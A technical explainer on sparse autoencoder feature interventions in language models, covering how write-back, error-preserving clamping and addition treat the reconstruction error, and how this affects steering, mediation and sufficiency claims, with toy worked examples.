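# Intervening on sparse autoencoder features when the reconstruction error carries part of the effect

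## Background: sparse autoencoders, reconstruction error and mediators

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that approximates a language model's internal state as a sum of a few parts, each of which a researcher can inspect and label. Researchers read these parts to see what the model represents while it processes a text. They also edit them, for instance by switching one off, to find out what it does or to change how the model behaves. The SAE never captures the whole internal state, and the model also uses what is left over, which is called the reconstruction error. Anyone who explains an output by the labelled parts therefore has to ask how much of the effect went through the reconstruction error instead.

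### From neurons to features

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a running sum, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. This view of the architecture goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The activation, h, is the vector the model computes at one layer and one token position. In models with a few billion parameters, h has a few thousand entries.

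Those entries, which researchers call neurons, are the obvious units to study because they come with the model and a program can go through them one by one. But many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is hard to label usefully, and switching it off would affect how the model processes all four kinds of text.

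A leading explanation is superposition. A model can represent far more concepts than h has entries if each concept corresponds to a direction (a weighted combination of many neurons) and the directions overlap slightly. The overlap does limited harm because only a few concepts are present in any one stretch of text. The case for treating individual neurons as meaningful units is especially weak in the residual stream, where, as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) points out, there is little reason to expect such units to line up with individual entries.

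But there are infinitely many directions, so no one can test them all. An SAE instead learns a finite list of them through training. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied this method to a one-layer transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity*, and Anthropic reports more than 4,000 features for a layer of 512 neurons. Here, a feature is one entry in the SAE's learned dictionary, together with its strength on a given input. A concept is the human idea that the feature's label names, such as plural number or baseball. Much of the literature uses "feature" for both, which makes it easy to assume that a feature matches its label.

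### The equations, and what they leave over

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns the activation into a long list of feature strengths, z, and the decoder turns that list back into a vector, the reconstruction ĥ:

z = σ(W(h − b) + c)

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

W is a matrix of learned weights, and b and c are learned offsets, or biases. Each dᵢ is a decoder direction, the vector that feature i adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The function σ, which varies between designs, sets most of the strengths to exactly zero. ReLU zeroes negative values, JumpReLU zeroes values below a learned threshold, and TopK keeps only the k largest. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) uses L₀ for the average number of active features.

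Training reduces the squared distance between h and ĥ while keeping z sparse, either through a penalty or, in TopK, through the fixed limit on active features. Allowing more active features usually reduces the distance further, but makes the description longer and harder to read.

The reconstruction error is what remains:

e = h − ĥ, and so h = b + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ + e

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2025) builds its method on this decomposition. The decomposition holds exactly for every input and every SAE, even one with random weights, because e is defined as the activation minus the SAE's reconstruction. It therefore gives no evidence that a dictionary is good. Judging that requires knowing how large e is, what it contains and how the model uses it.

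For example, suppose that h = (2.2, 1.1, 0.5), the bias is zero, and only two features are active. One has direction (1, 0, 0) and strength 2, and the other has direction (0, 1, 0) and strength 1. The reconstruction is then (2, 1, 0) and the error is (0.2, 0.1, 0.5). The last entry of the error comes from a direction that no active feature covers. The first two entries are nonzero because the encoder set the strengths of the active features slightly too low. So the error can also include part of a concept that is in the dictionary.

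### Fraction of variance unexplained

The usual summary of the error's size is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, give it in a form that carries over directly to this notation:

FVU = average of ‖h − ĥ‖² ÷ average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the mean activation and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. A value of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an SAE that always returned the mean would score 1. A value of 0.2 means that the squared length of the error averages one fifth of the squared distance between activations and their mean. The square root of 0.2 is about 0.45, so in root-mean-square terms the error is nearly half as long as the variation the SAE is meant to capture.

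Variance measures the size of a component of h, but later layers may respond strongly to a small component and hardly at all to a large one. Only an intervention can show how strongly they respond. An unexplained fifth of the variance therefore doesn't imply that the dictionary lacks a fifth of the model's concepts, or that a fifth of the model's behaviour depends on the error.

Published values are also not all comparable. Many papers report the complement, the fraction of variance explained, so their 0.8 is an FVU of 0.2. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) computes this fraction from the variance of the error, which ignores any constant offset between h and ĥ. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) does not subtract the mean from the activations, so its figure is a share of their total squared length. This can make the same error look smaller. If the mean vector's squared length equals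 the variance, an FVU of 0.2 becomes 0.1.

A further trap arises from what researchers call massive activations, a few extremely large values that can put most of the variance along a single direction. Delisle and Tan split the score accordingly. If a share w of the variance lies along that direction, then

FVU = w × (FVU along it) + (1 − w) × (FVU elsewhere)

If w = 0.99, reconstruction is perfect along the dominant direction, and 30% of the remaining variance is left in e, the reported FVU is 0.003. A reader who sees only that number would conclude that e contains almost nothing.

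### What a feature's label rests on

Researchers typically label a feature by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly and asking a person or a language model to describe what the texts have in common. If the texts all contain plural nouns, they label the feature "plural noun". The label is based on a correlation between inputs and the feature's activation, so it isn't evidence of how changing that activation would affect the model's later computation.

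A feature may fire on plural nouns without controlling the verb form, for several reasons. Later layers may not use the feature's decoder direction, or may use it for something that merely tends to accompany plural nouns. The verb form may instead depend on another component that fires on the same texts. The architecture also separates detection from generation, which Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, assign to the encoder and decoder respectively. A feature's encoder weights determine whether it fires, whereas an edit changes the activation along its decoder direction, which is a different vector. The label comes from observing when the feature fires, and the standard training objective has no term for how the model later uses the decoder direction.

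*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research organised around causation, classes SAEs as a correlational method. The features they find are possible causes, and an experimenter has to intervene to find out which ones are actual causes. The survey also notes a drawback of using features instead of neurons. Unlike neurons and layers, which are part of the model's own computation, features come from a separately trained module that may not match that computation.

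### Mediators and activation patching

A mediator is an intermediate variable through which a change in the input changes the output. Suppose a woman's commute, including the walk to and from her car, takes 30 minutes on a dry day and 50 on a rainy one. The total effect of rain is 20 minutes. Rain adds time partly by slowing traffic, which is one mediator, and partly by making her walk more carefully. If roadworks on a dry day slow traffic exactly as much as rain would, and the commute then takes 45 minutes, the indirect effect of rain through traffic is 15 minutes. The direct effect is the effect of rain through everything except the chosen mediator. If the commute takes 35 minutes when it rains but traffic moves as on a dry day, the direct effect is 5 minutes.

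For a language model, the input is a text and the outcome is a number the experimenter computes from the model's predictions. Marks and colleagues use the texts "The teacher" and "The teachers". Their metric, m, is the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is". The total effect of making the noun plural is m on the second text minus m on the first. This effect depends only on the inputs and outputs, so measuring it does not identify which components inside the model are responsible.

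Activation patching measures the indirect effect of a component by copying its value from one run into another. The experimenter first runs the model on "The teachers" and saves the value of the component, say one neuron. She then runs it on "The teacher", overwrites that neuron with the saved value and lets the later layers compute as usual. The indirect effect is m in this patched run minus m in the ordinary run on "The teacher". Researchers often write the overwriting step as do(a = a′). The order of subtraction varies between papers. Mueller and colleagues subtract the patched value of m from the unpatched one, so the signs of published effects need checking before comparing them.

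Patching requires a separate run for every component, which takes a lot of compute for a dictionary with many thousands of features. Attribution patching estimates the same quantity for all components at once by multiplying the slope of m with respect to each component by the difference between that component's two values. This straight-line approximation can be inaccurate where the model's response is curved, and Mueller and colleagues do not count it as a causal test in itself.

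The replacement value does not have to come from another text. Ablation replaces a component's value with zero or with its average over a dataset. Clamping sets a feature's strength to a chosen value, high or low. Steering means editing activations while the model generates text, so that the output shows a chosen concept. The direction to add can come from an SAE feature or from a difference-in-means vector, which is the mean activation on texts with the concept minus the mean on texts without it. Steering benchmarks compare features with simple alternatives of this kind. As Mueller and colleagues stress, the choice of replacement value strongly affects which components appear to matter, so an indirect effect is always specific to the edit used to measure it.

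Ablation also gives a way to test a whole set of components, which researchers call a circuit. Faithfulness is the share of the model's task performance that remains when everything outside the set is ablated. Marks and colleagues compute it as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(M) − m(∅))

where m(C) is the average metric with only the circuit C intact, m(M) is the average for the full model, and m(∅) is the average with every component ablated. A circuit that preserves all of the performance scores 1.

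### Two paths from one activation

The residual stream at a given layer, taken over all token positions, is what Mueller and colleagues call a causal bottleneck. If an experimenter replaces all of its activations with those from another text, the output becomes the one that the other text would have produced. The indirect effect through these activations is therefore the whole total effect. Now let h and h′ be the activations at one position on the two texts. The bias cancels, and the difference between them is

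h′ − h = Σᵢ (z′ᵢ − zᵢ)dᵢ + (e′ − e)

The later layers take h, the sum of the reconstruction and the error, as input. A change in the model's input can therefore affect the output through the features, the error, or both, but only the features have labels.

Researchers derive z and e from h and add them to the causal graph, the diagram of which variables influence which. The model itself doesn't compute either one. Marks and colleagues draw the graph with a node for each feature and a node for the error at each token position. An error node is the reconstruction error treated as one unlabelled unit. It is much coarser than a feature node, which holds a single number, because it holds as many numbers as h.

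The effects along the two paths need not add up to the total. Suppose m is the product of one quantity carried by z and another carried by e, and both are 0 on the first text and 1 on the second. Patching only z or only e leaves m at 0, but patching both moves it to 1. If either quantity were instead enough to move m to 1, the effect along each path would equal the total, and their sum would be twice the total. So a small indirect effect through the error does not establish that the features carry the rest of the effect.

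Even when a feature's label fits well, the reconstruction error e can carry some of the same information. A feature called "plural noun" might fire on every plural noun and on nothing else, while e also contains information about grammatical number that later layers use to choose the verb form. Setting the feature to zero while keeping the error would leave that information in place.

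## How each kind of edit treats the error

Editing a feature affects later layers by changing the whole activation, which includes the error. Every editing method therefore either keeps the error or changes it. A researcher who reports "setting a feature to zero" may have kept the error or deleted it, and the measured effect can be several times larger with one method than the other.

### Three edits

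Suppose an experimenter wants to move feature i from its current strength zᵢ to a new value v. Changing that one number and decoding again turns the reconstruction ĥ into ĥ + (v − zᵢ)dᵢ. She then has to pass a vector, written h* here, to the later layers. Three choices are common:

Write-back: h* = ĥ + (v − zᵢ)dᵢ

Error-preserving clamping: h* = ĥ + (v − zᵢ)dᵢ + e

Addition: h* = h + s·dᵢ

In the last formula, s is a step size that the experimenter picks.

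Write-back drops the error. For example, *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) inserts an SAE at the first hidden layer of a small language model, passes on the reconstruction in place of the original activation, and fixes one feature at each of eleven values in turn, so the error cannot reach the output. The error is also easy to drop by accident. In SAELens, a software library for SAEs documented by Decode Research, calling the SAE on an activation returns only the decoded features. A script that edits the feature strengths, decodes them and passes the result to the next layer therefore deletes the error unless it adds it back.

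Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) made error-preserving clamping widely known with *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of Claude 3 Sonnet. At every token position, they split the residual stream into reconstruction and error, changed one feature in the reconstruction, and left the error unchanged. Their SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance, so the error could account for up to 35%, and deleting that much would have been a large edit in itself. Jørgensen and Hansen use the same procedure. They compute the error, overwrite one feature strength, decode, and add the error back, including at the special token that marks the beginning of the text.

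Addition is the main SAE method in the *AxBench* steering benchmark (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), where s is a steering factor times the feature's maximum activation. Addition needs only the decoder direction, so the experimenter doesn't have to run the encoder or compute an error.

### A worked example

Suppose an activation is h = (2, 1) and an SAE has no bias and a single feature, with decoder direction (1, 0). The encoder returns 0.9 times the first entry of h, so the feature's strength is 1.8, the reconstruction is (1.8, 0) and the error is (0.2, 1). The later layers compute h₁ + 3h₂, which is 5 for the original activation.

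Setting v = 0 ablates the feature. Write-back then passes on (0, 0), and the output falls by 5 to 0. Error-preserving clamping passes on (0.2, 1), and the output falls by only 1.8 to 3.2. The additional drop of 3.2 under write-back comes from removing the error, which had contributed 0.2 + 3 × 1 to the output. An experimenter who used write-back and compared the result with the original model would therefore estimate the feature's effect at nearly three times its actual size. Most of the excess comes from the second entry of h, where the feature's decoder direction is zero.

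The −1.8 change is also incomplete because the error still holds a tenth of the first entry of h. A concept represented by that entry would partly survive the ablation. Running the encoder again on the edited activation gives 0.18, not 0, so the feature would still be weakly active.

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, reject write-back for the reason that the example illustrates. They work with vision models, which split an image into patches and compute an activation for each. They want to find out what an SAE feature represents by editing it and turning the edited activations back into a picture. Their concern is that reconstruction can introduce errors in every dimension, which would mix with the change they intended to make. So they keep the original patch activations and add only the change due to the selected feature:

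h* = h + (γ − 1)zᵢdᵢ

Here γ is a scaling factor. A value of 1 returns the original activation exactly, 0 ablates the feature, and a negative value pushes it below zero. The edit applies only to the smallest set of patches that holds at least 80% of the feature's total activation, and always to at least four patches, to avoid disturbing parts of the image where the feature hardly matters.

The resulting pictures can separate features that fire on nearly the same image regions, such as one for the presence of a pattern and one for its density. To test whether the pictures help explain a feature, Gu and colleagues had a language model predict which of two new images would activate the feature more strongly. For one vision model, adding the edited pictures to a set of strongly activating examples raised accuracy from 66.3% to 68.2% on bird photographs, but lowered it from 74.7% to 71.4% on the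 general image collection ImageNet. The test didn't compare the error-preserving edit with write-back, so it doesn't show how much distortion was avoided by keeping the error, which Gu and colleagues justify with the algebraic argument.

### Why clamping is a form of addition

Since ĥ + e = h, the formula for error-preserving clamping becomes

h* = ĥ + (v − zᵢ)dᵢ + e = h + (v − zᵢ)dᵢ

This clamp is addition with step size s = v − zᵢ. The error cancels whatever its size or content, so an experimenter can clamp a feature without computing the error. The edit depends on the SAE only through zᵢ and dᵢ, so it isn't affected by how well the SAE reconstructs the rest of the activation.

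The same substitution works for several features at once because their changes add up. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) uses it to copy the strengths of a group of features from a donor sentence to a recipient sentence. The edit adds the decoded difference between the donor's and recipient's strengths to the recipient's activation, and leaves the recipient's other features and its error in place.

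*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes ablation as zeroing the feature and decoding again, and equates this with subtracting zᵢdᵢ from the residual stream. The two match only if the reconstruction error e is added back after decoding. If the decoder's output alone replaced the activation h, the result would be h − zᵢdᵢ − e. A reader who finds only the words "zero and decode again" needs the formula or the code to tell whether the error was kept. The paper also notes that this ablation can test what the feature does once it is active, but not which inputs activate it.

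### Fixed step or fixed end value

Clamping sets the feature to a fixed value, so the amount it adds depends on how active the feature already is, while addition adds the same amount at every token and lets the final value vary. The table shows the multiple of dᵢ that each edit adds at three tokens, where the feature's current strength is 0, 1.8 and 5. All the edits in the table keep the reconstruction error.

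| Edit | Step | zᵢ = 0 | zᵢ = 1.8 | zᵢ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | −zᵢ | 0 | −1.8 | −5 |
| Clamping to 4 | 4 − zᵢ | +4 | +2.2 | −1 |
| Minimum clamping to 4 | max(4 − zᵢ, 0) | +4 | +2.2 | 0 |
| Addition of 4 | 4 | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| Scaling by 2 | (2 − 1)zᵢ | 0 | +1.8 | +5 |

Clamping to 4 weakens the feature at the token where it was strongest. Minimum clamping, a variant that Wu and colleagues tried, raises the feature to the target but never lowers it. Scaling does nothing where the feature is inactive, so it can strengthen or suppress a concept but can't introduce one. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a study of models that control robots, uses scaling to steer behaviour without overwriting the rest of the model's internal state.

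*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) uses both kinds of target to edit single features while a model answers multiple-choice questions. It applies the same update formula with v set to zero, the feature's mean, or the current strength plus one, two or four standard deviations. Zero and the mean are fixed end values, while adding standard deviations changes the feature by the same amount at every token. Setting the feature to its mean also activates it slightly at tokens where it was inactive, whereas setting it to zero leaves those tokens unchanged.

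Clamping a feature is closer to adding a fixed vector when the clamp value is large. Templeton and colleagues typically clamped features to between −10 and 10 times their maximum over the training data. Interesting results usually required values outside the observed range. They suspected this was because they changed one feature at a time, while related features tend to be active together in ordinary text. Clamping to 10 times the maximum raises a feature by 9 to 10 times the maximum at any token where it starts within its normal range, so it is nearly the same as adding a fixed vector everywhere. In their best-known example, such a clamp on a Golden Gate Bridge feature made the model identify itself as the bridge. Ablation removes whatever activation the feature has at each token, so no fixed vector can reproduce it.

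In *AxBench*, clamping scored lower on average than addition, and the cause is unclear. The error cancels, so it can't explain the gap. Clamping strong activations downwards doesn't seem to explain it either, because minimum clamping made no significant difference. The paper's printed formula takes zᵢ from the encoder's linear output, before the function σ that sets most strengths to zero. This is probably shorthand. A reproduction that followed it literally would take a strength of, say, −3 at a token where the feature is inactive, and would add v + 3 instead of v.

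Papers also report clamp values in different units. Templeton et al. and Wu et al. give multiples of a feature's maximum activation, while Jørgensen and Hansen clamp to absolute values from 100 to 575 and choose the best one for each feature and label. The quantity to compare across papers is the length of the vector that an edit adds, which is |v − zᵢ| times the length of dᵢ.

### Choosing the baseline

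An effect is a difference between two runs, so the comparison run matters as much as the edit. For error-preserving edits, the right comparison is the unedited model on the same prompt, which *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* uses. The two runs then differ only by the chosen step along dᵢ. As a quick test of the code, setting v = zᵢ should reproduce the original output up to rounding. If it doesn't, the code is changing something besides the feature.

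Write-back fails that test because it removes the error even when v = zᵢ. The right comparison is therefore a run with the unedited reconstruction. Write m(x) for the metric when the layer's activation is x. The difference from the original model then splits into two parts:

m(h*) − m(h) = [m(h*) − m(ĥ)] + [m(ĥ) − m(h)]

The first bracket is the effect of editing the feature, and the second is the effect of dropping the error. In the worked example, the unedited reconstruction (1.8, 0) gives an output of 1.8, so the feature's effect is 0 − 1.8 = −1.8 and the effect of dropping the error is 1.8 − 5 = −3.2. The second bracket doesn't involve the feature, but it is informative about the SAE. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* measures the two effects separately. It passes only the reconstruction to the rest of the model to test how faithful the SAE is, and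 uses error-preserving edits to test what the features do.

With the right baseline, write-back gives −1.8 here, the same as error-preserving clamping. This agreement depends on the output being a weighted sum of the entries of h. Suppose instead that the later layers multiply the two entries, so that the original output is 2 × 1 = 2. Error-preserving ablation gives 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, a change of −1.8. Under write-back, the unedited reconstruction gives 1.8 × 0 = 0 and the edited one gives 0 × 0 = 0. The feature appears to have no effect because the later layers use it only in combination with something that the error carries. Even with the right baseline, write-back measures the feature's effect in a model without the error, which can differ from its effect in the original model because the later layers of a real language model are not linear. Error-preserving edits are therefore the better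 choice for claims about the original model.

### Edits at several layers

An experimenter with SAEs at more than one layer must also decide how to treat the errors at later layers. An edit at an early layer changes the activations at later layers, and so changes their features and errors. She can recompute the later errors from the new activations or freeze them at their values from the unedited run.

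Suppose the SAE in the worked example sits at the later layer, and an edit at an earlier layer moves the activation there from (2, 1) to (1, 0). The encoder returns 0.9, so the new reconstruction is (0.9, 0) and the error is (0.1, 0). If the experimenter recomputes the error, the reconstruction and error add up to (1, 0), the output is 1, and the effect of the earlier edit is −4. If she freezes the error at (0.2, 1), the layers after the SAE receive (1.1, 1), the output is 4.1, and the effect is only −0.9. The remaining −3.1 comes from the change in the SAE's error, which freezing prevents.

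Recomputing the error measures the edit's effect on the model's output. The reconstruction plus the recomputed error always equals the current activation, so the later SAE doesn't interfere with the model. Freezing the error measures only how much of the effect the later layer's features pass on while that layer's error is held fixed. This is the relevant test for a claim about a chain of labelled features, such as "this feature activates that one, which changes the verb". In the example, a researcher who tested the chain only with recomputed errors would miss that most of the effect bypassed the later feature.

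Freezing the error combines features from one run with an error from another, a combination that might never arise from any text. It also requires an unedited run with the same tokens in the same positions. This is easy with a fixed text, but when the model generates its own text, the edited and unedited versions have no matching positions once they diverge. Only the error should be frozen, because freezing the later features too would restore the old activation and cancel the earlier edit.

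She can make a similar mistake when she edits features at both layers. The step at the later layer is v minus the feature's strength in the current run. In the example, the earlier edit has already lowered that strength from 1.8 to 0.9, so ablation should subtract 0.9. Subtracting the old value of 1.8 would leave the feature at −0.9.

*ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) studies a related choice, but replaces activations with reconstructions and so drops the error at every edited layer. The paper's teacher-forced replacement gives each SAE the activation from the unmodified model, which isolates the quality of each reconstruction. Its sequential-online replacement corresponds to using several SAEs together. Each SAE receives the activation produced by the earlier replacements, which can differ from those it was trained on.

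They also checked whether replacing several layers together reduces prediction quality by as much as the sum of the losses from replacing each layer alone. For ordinary SAEs at four layers of Pythia-1.4B, an open language model, the joint loss under sequential replacement was far smaller than the sum, especially when few features were active. This is probably because the residual stream carries much of the same information from layer to layer, so separate replacements damage some of the same information and the sum counts that damage more than once. They didn't test error-preserving edits to single features, but the overlap between layers is a property of the model, so it would affect those edits too. Effects measured one layer at a time are therefore a poor guide to the effect of a multi-layer edit.

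### The practical rule and its limit

Adding (v − zᵢ)dᵢ to the original activation and comparing the result with an unedited run on the same prompt shows what a feature contributes in the model as it actually runs. In this test, the errors of any SAEs at later layers are allowed to change. Write-back is for testing the SAE itself, and frozen errors are for testing whether an effect passes through particular later features.

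This procedure does not measure how much the output depends on the error at the edited layer, because the error is identical in both runs. In the worked example, ablating the feature changes the output by −1.8 whether e = (0.2, 1) or e = (0.2, 0), although the error contributes 3.2 to the output in the first case and 0.2 in the second. Attribution graphs estimate how much each feature and error node contributes to an output. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* reports that error nodes in these graphs often carry a non-trivial share of the influence, especially on complex or unusual prompts. An experimenter has to change the error itself to measure that share.

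## Which causal claim is being made, and what an unmodelled path does to it

How much the reconstruction error's share of the effect matters depends on what a researcher wants to conclude. Someone who edits a "plural noun" feature and sees the verb change may write that the feature controls verb number. That claim could mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | What it asserts | Evidence it needs |
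|---|---|---|
| Steering | Moving the activation along this direction changes the output. | An edited run and an unedited run on the same text |
| Mediation | When the input changes, this feature carries part of the model's normal response. | A run with the feature at the value it takes on another text, set against the total effect and the effect through the error |
| Sufficiency | This set of features is enough to produce the behaviour. | A run in which only the set keeps its values, and the error gets the same treatment as everything else outside the set |
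| Variable | This feature is the model's variable for the concept. | Edits that have the same effect as changing the concept, on many texts and with many different errors |

The steering claim is about the effect of an edit, and the SAE's reconstruction error doesn't undermine it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) defines this effect as the average of F(H + Δ(H)) − F(H) over a set of prompts. Here F is the model's output as a function of the activation H, and Δ(H) is the edit, which keeps the SAE's error. The definition doesn't refer to the feature's label or its role in unedited runs. Experimenters can measure the effect directly, and they have to, because how a feature's activation varies with behaviour does not in general determine the effect.

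### Why successful steering does not show mediation

In the toy model from the previous section, the activation is h = (2, 1), the SAE's only feature has decoder direction (1, 0), and the later layers compute h₁ + 3h₂. For rounder numbers, the encoder now subtracts 0.2 from the first entry instead of multiplying it by 0.9, and sets any negative result to zero. The feature's strength is still 1.8 and the error (0.2, 1). A second text, the counterfactual input, has activation (1, 0), so the feature's strength is 0.8 and the error is (0.2, 0). Switching from the original text to the counterfactual one lowers the output from 5 to 1, a total effect of −4.

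Patching only the feature gives the activation (1, 1) and lowers the output by 1, to 4. Patching only the error gives (2, 0) and lowers the output by 3, to 2. So the feature normally carries a quarter of the effect.

Now suppose the experimenter steers by adding −4 times the decoder direction. The activation becomes (−2, 1) and the output becomes 1, exactly as on the counterfactual text. This matching output supports only the steering claim, because the step was four times as long as the feature's natural change and made up for a contribution that normally comes from the error. The step also pushed the feature's strength to −2.2, a value this encoder never returns. Testing mediation requires values that the feature takes on real texts.

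Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how patching along a direction, even with natural values, can change the output through a pathway that the model normally leaves unused. Suppose that the activation is (0, 0) on one text and (1, 0) on another, and that the output is just the second entry. The texts differ only in the first entry, which later layers ignore, so the total effect is zero. But that difference also makes them differ by 0.71 along the direction halfway between the two axes, roughly (0.71, 0.71). Patching the second text's value along this direction into the first text adds 0.71 × (0.71, 0.71) = (0.5, 0.5), which raises the output by 0.5.

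If that direction belongs to an SAE feature whose strength rises by 0.71, the reconstruction changes by (0.5, 0.5) while the activation changes by (1, 0). The error changes by the difference, (0.5, −0.5). The effect is +0.5 through the feature and −0.5 through the error, so the two cancel and the model's response doesn't change. An experimenter who patches only the feature would see the +0.5 and wrongly conclude that the feature mediates a change in the response.

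Makelov and colleagues found a direction of this kind in GPT-2 Small on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare the results with patching the whole activation of the same component. Patching along the direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, whereas patching the whole activation increased it by 8%.

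Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS directions on movie-review sentiment in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open language model. At the last layer, patching along one direction moved the output about three times as far as patching the whole activation. Across their tests at that layer, much of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective, so that it aimed at the total effect instead of rewarding ever larger effects. The experiments did not cover SAE decoder directions, which are trained differently. But a similar bias is plausible when a researcher searches thousands of features for the one with the largest effect, because that search also selects for size. As a safeguard, Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place, which takes one extra run per pair of texts.

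### Splitting a total effect with four runs

Let m(z, e) be the metric when the layer's activation is built from feature strengths z and error e. Two texts supply two values of each, which an experimenter can combine in four ways. The combinations (z, e) and (z′, e′) are ordinary runs on the two texts. The other two runs each take the features from one text and the error from the other. The total effect then splits exactly into three parts:

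Total = m(z′, e′) − m(z, e)

Feature part = m(z′, e) − m(z, e)

Error part = m(z, e′) − m(z, e)

Interaction = m(z′, e′) − m(z′, e) − m(z, e′) + m(z, e)

The interaction is the part of the total that neither change produces alone. The table gives the toy model's results under two output rules. One is the weighted sum used so far, and the other adds the product of the two entries to that sum.

| Features from | Error from | Activation | h₁ + 3h₂ | h₁ + 3h₂ + h₁h₂ |
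|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | (2, 1) | 5 | 7 |
| Counterfactual | Original | (1, 1) | 4 | 5 |
| Original | Counterfactual | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Counterfactual | Counterfactual | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

With the weighted sum, −4 = −1 − 3, so the interaction is zero. With the product, −6 = −2 − 5 + 1, so the interaction is +1. The two changes together therefore lower the output by 6, which is less than the sum of their separate effects, 7.

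Statisticians use the same expression. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes a scheme by Tyler VanderWeele in which one term, the mediated interaction, combines four potential outcomes with the same pattern of signs. In his scheme, an exposure affects the outcome both directly and through a mediator. Here the change of text is the exposure, the features are the mediator, and the error takes the place of the direct path.

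Anyone reporting a percentage has to state how it treats the interaction. In the version with the product, the error part is 5/6 of the total, or 83%. But if the experimenter changes the features first, changing the error then lowers the output from 5 to 1, a drop of 4, or 67% of the total. Dividing the error part by the sum of the two separate effects gives 5/7, or 71%. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* criticises an earlier method for that kind of division, because the separate effects need not sum to the total, so the result is not a share of it. Readers can work out whichever share they need if a paper reports all four values of m.

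The interaction also quantifies the two extreme cases from the background section. If the output changes only when the features and the error both change, the interaction equals the total effect. If either change is enough, the interaction is minus the total effect, and each part on its own looks like a complete explanation.

The total in the formula equals the model's full response if the experimenter patches the layer at every token position, in texts of the same length whose tokens line up. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that patching the final layer's activation at the last position is also enough. At other subsets of positions, the four runs split only the effect through those positions, which may be larger or smaller than the model's full response. In Pythia-410m, for example, patching the whole activation at only the adjective and verb positions of a sentiment sentence gave about 120% of the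 total effect at two layers.

The feature part also covers every feature in the dictionary. Separating one feature's effect from those of the other features and the error takes three groups and eight runs. Four runs are enough if the experimenter groups the other features with the error, but then she can't tell how much of that group's effect comes from the error.

The two mixed runs may produce activations that no text would, so a large interaction could partly reflect how the model responds to unfamiliar activations.

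### Sufficiency depends on what happens to the error

A set of features can mediate a behaviour without being enough to produce it. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's example of a drug that activates certain proteins and then attacks a disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins have any effect alone. If a feature and the error work together in this way, ablating either one removes the whole behaviour, so the feature is necessary but not sufficient.

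The faithfulness score from the background section tests sufficiency directly, but the result depends on how the experimenter ablates the error. In the toy model with the weighted sum, ablating to zero gives an output of 1.8 with the feature alone, 5 with everything intact and 0 with everything ablated, so the feature's faithfulness on the original text is 1.8 ÷ 5 = 0.36. Ablating to the average of the two texts replaces the error with (0.2, 0.5) and the feature's strength with 1.3. The output is then 3.5 with only the feature intact and 3 with everything ablated, so faithfulness is (3.5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 3) = 0.25. The second figure matches the feature's share in the four runs because both tests measure the difference between the two texts. Ablating to zero also counts the part of the activation that the texts share.

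Marks and colleagues allow error nodes in their circuits. In the toy model, a circuit with both the feature and the error scores 1, which supports the claim that the feature and the unlabelled error are sufficient together. To know whether the labelled features are sufficient on their own, a reader needs the score without the error nodes.

### Causal abstraction and lossy maps

The variable claim relates two causal models. The detailed model is the language model, with thousands of numbers at every layer, and the simple model is a description such as "the number of the noun determines the form of the verb". The simple model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one if it correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the detailed one. This requires a map, usually written τ, that translates each state of the detailed model into a state of the simple one. For an SAE, τ takes an activation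 and returns feature strengths, which the labels connect to concepts.

The map from activations to feature strengths normally loses information. With a ReLU encoder, each active feature's strength fixes one weighted sum of the activation's entries, while an inactive feature only sets a limit on another. If 50 features are active and the activation has 2,000 entries, many different activations have the same feature strengths and differ only in the reconstruction error.

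Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, set out when such a loss matters. Existing definitions of abstraction need what they call the abstract invariance condition, which rules out giving two detailed states the same simple description if they have different downstream effects. For a single layer it becomes:

if τ(h) = τ(h̃), then τ(f(h, u)) = τ(f(h̃, u)) for every u

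Here h and h̃ are two possible activations, f is the later computation, and u is everything else that affects the result. On the right-hand side, τ translates the result into the simple model's terms, such as "singular verb" or "plural verb".

The toy model violates the condition. The activations (2, 1) and (2, 0) both give the feature a strength of 1.8, but the outputs are 5 and 2, so the feature's strength doesn't determine the output. A large error doesn't violate the condition if later layers don't use it or if the feature strengths fully determine it.

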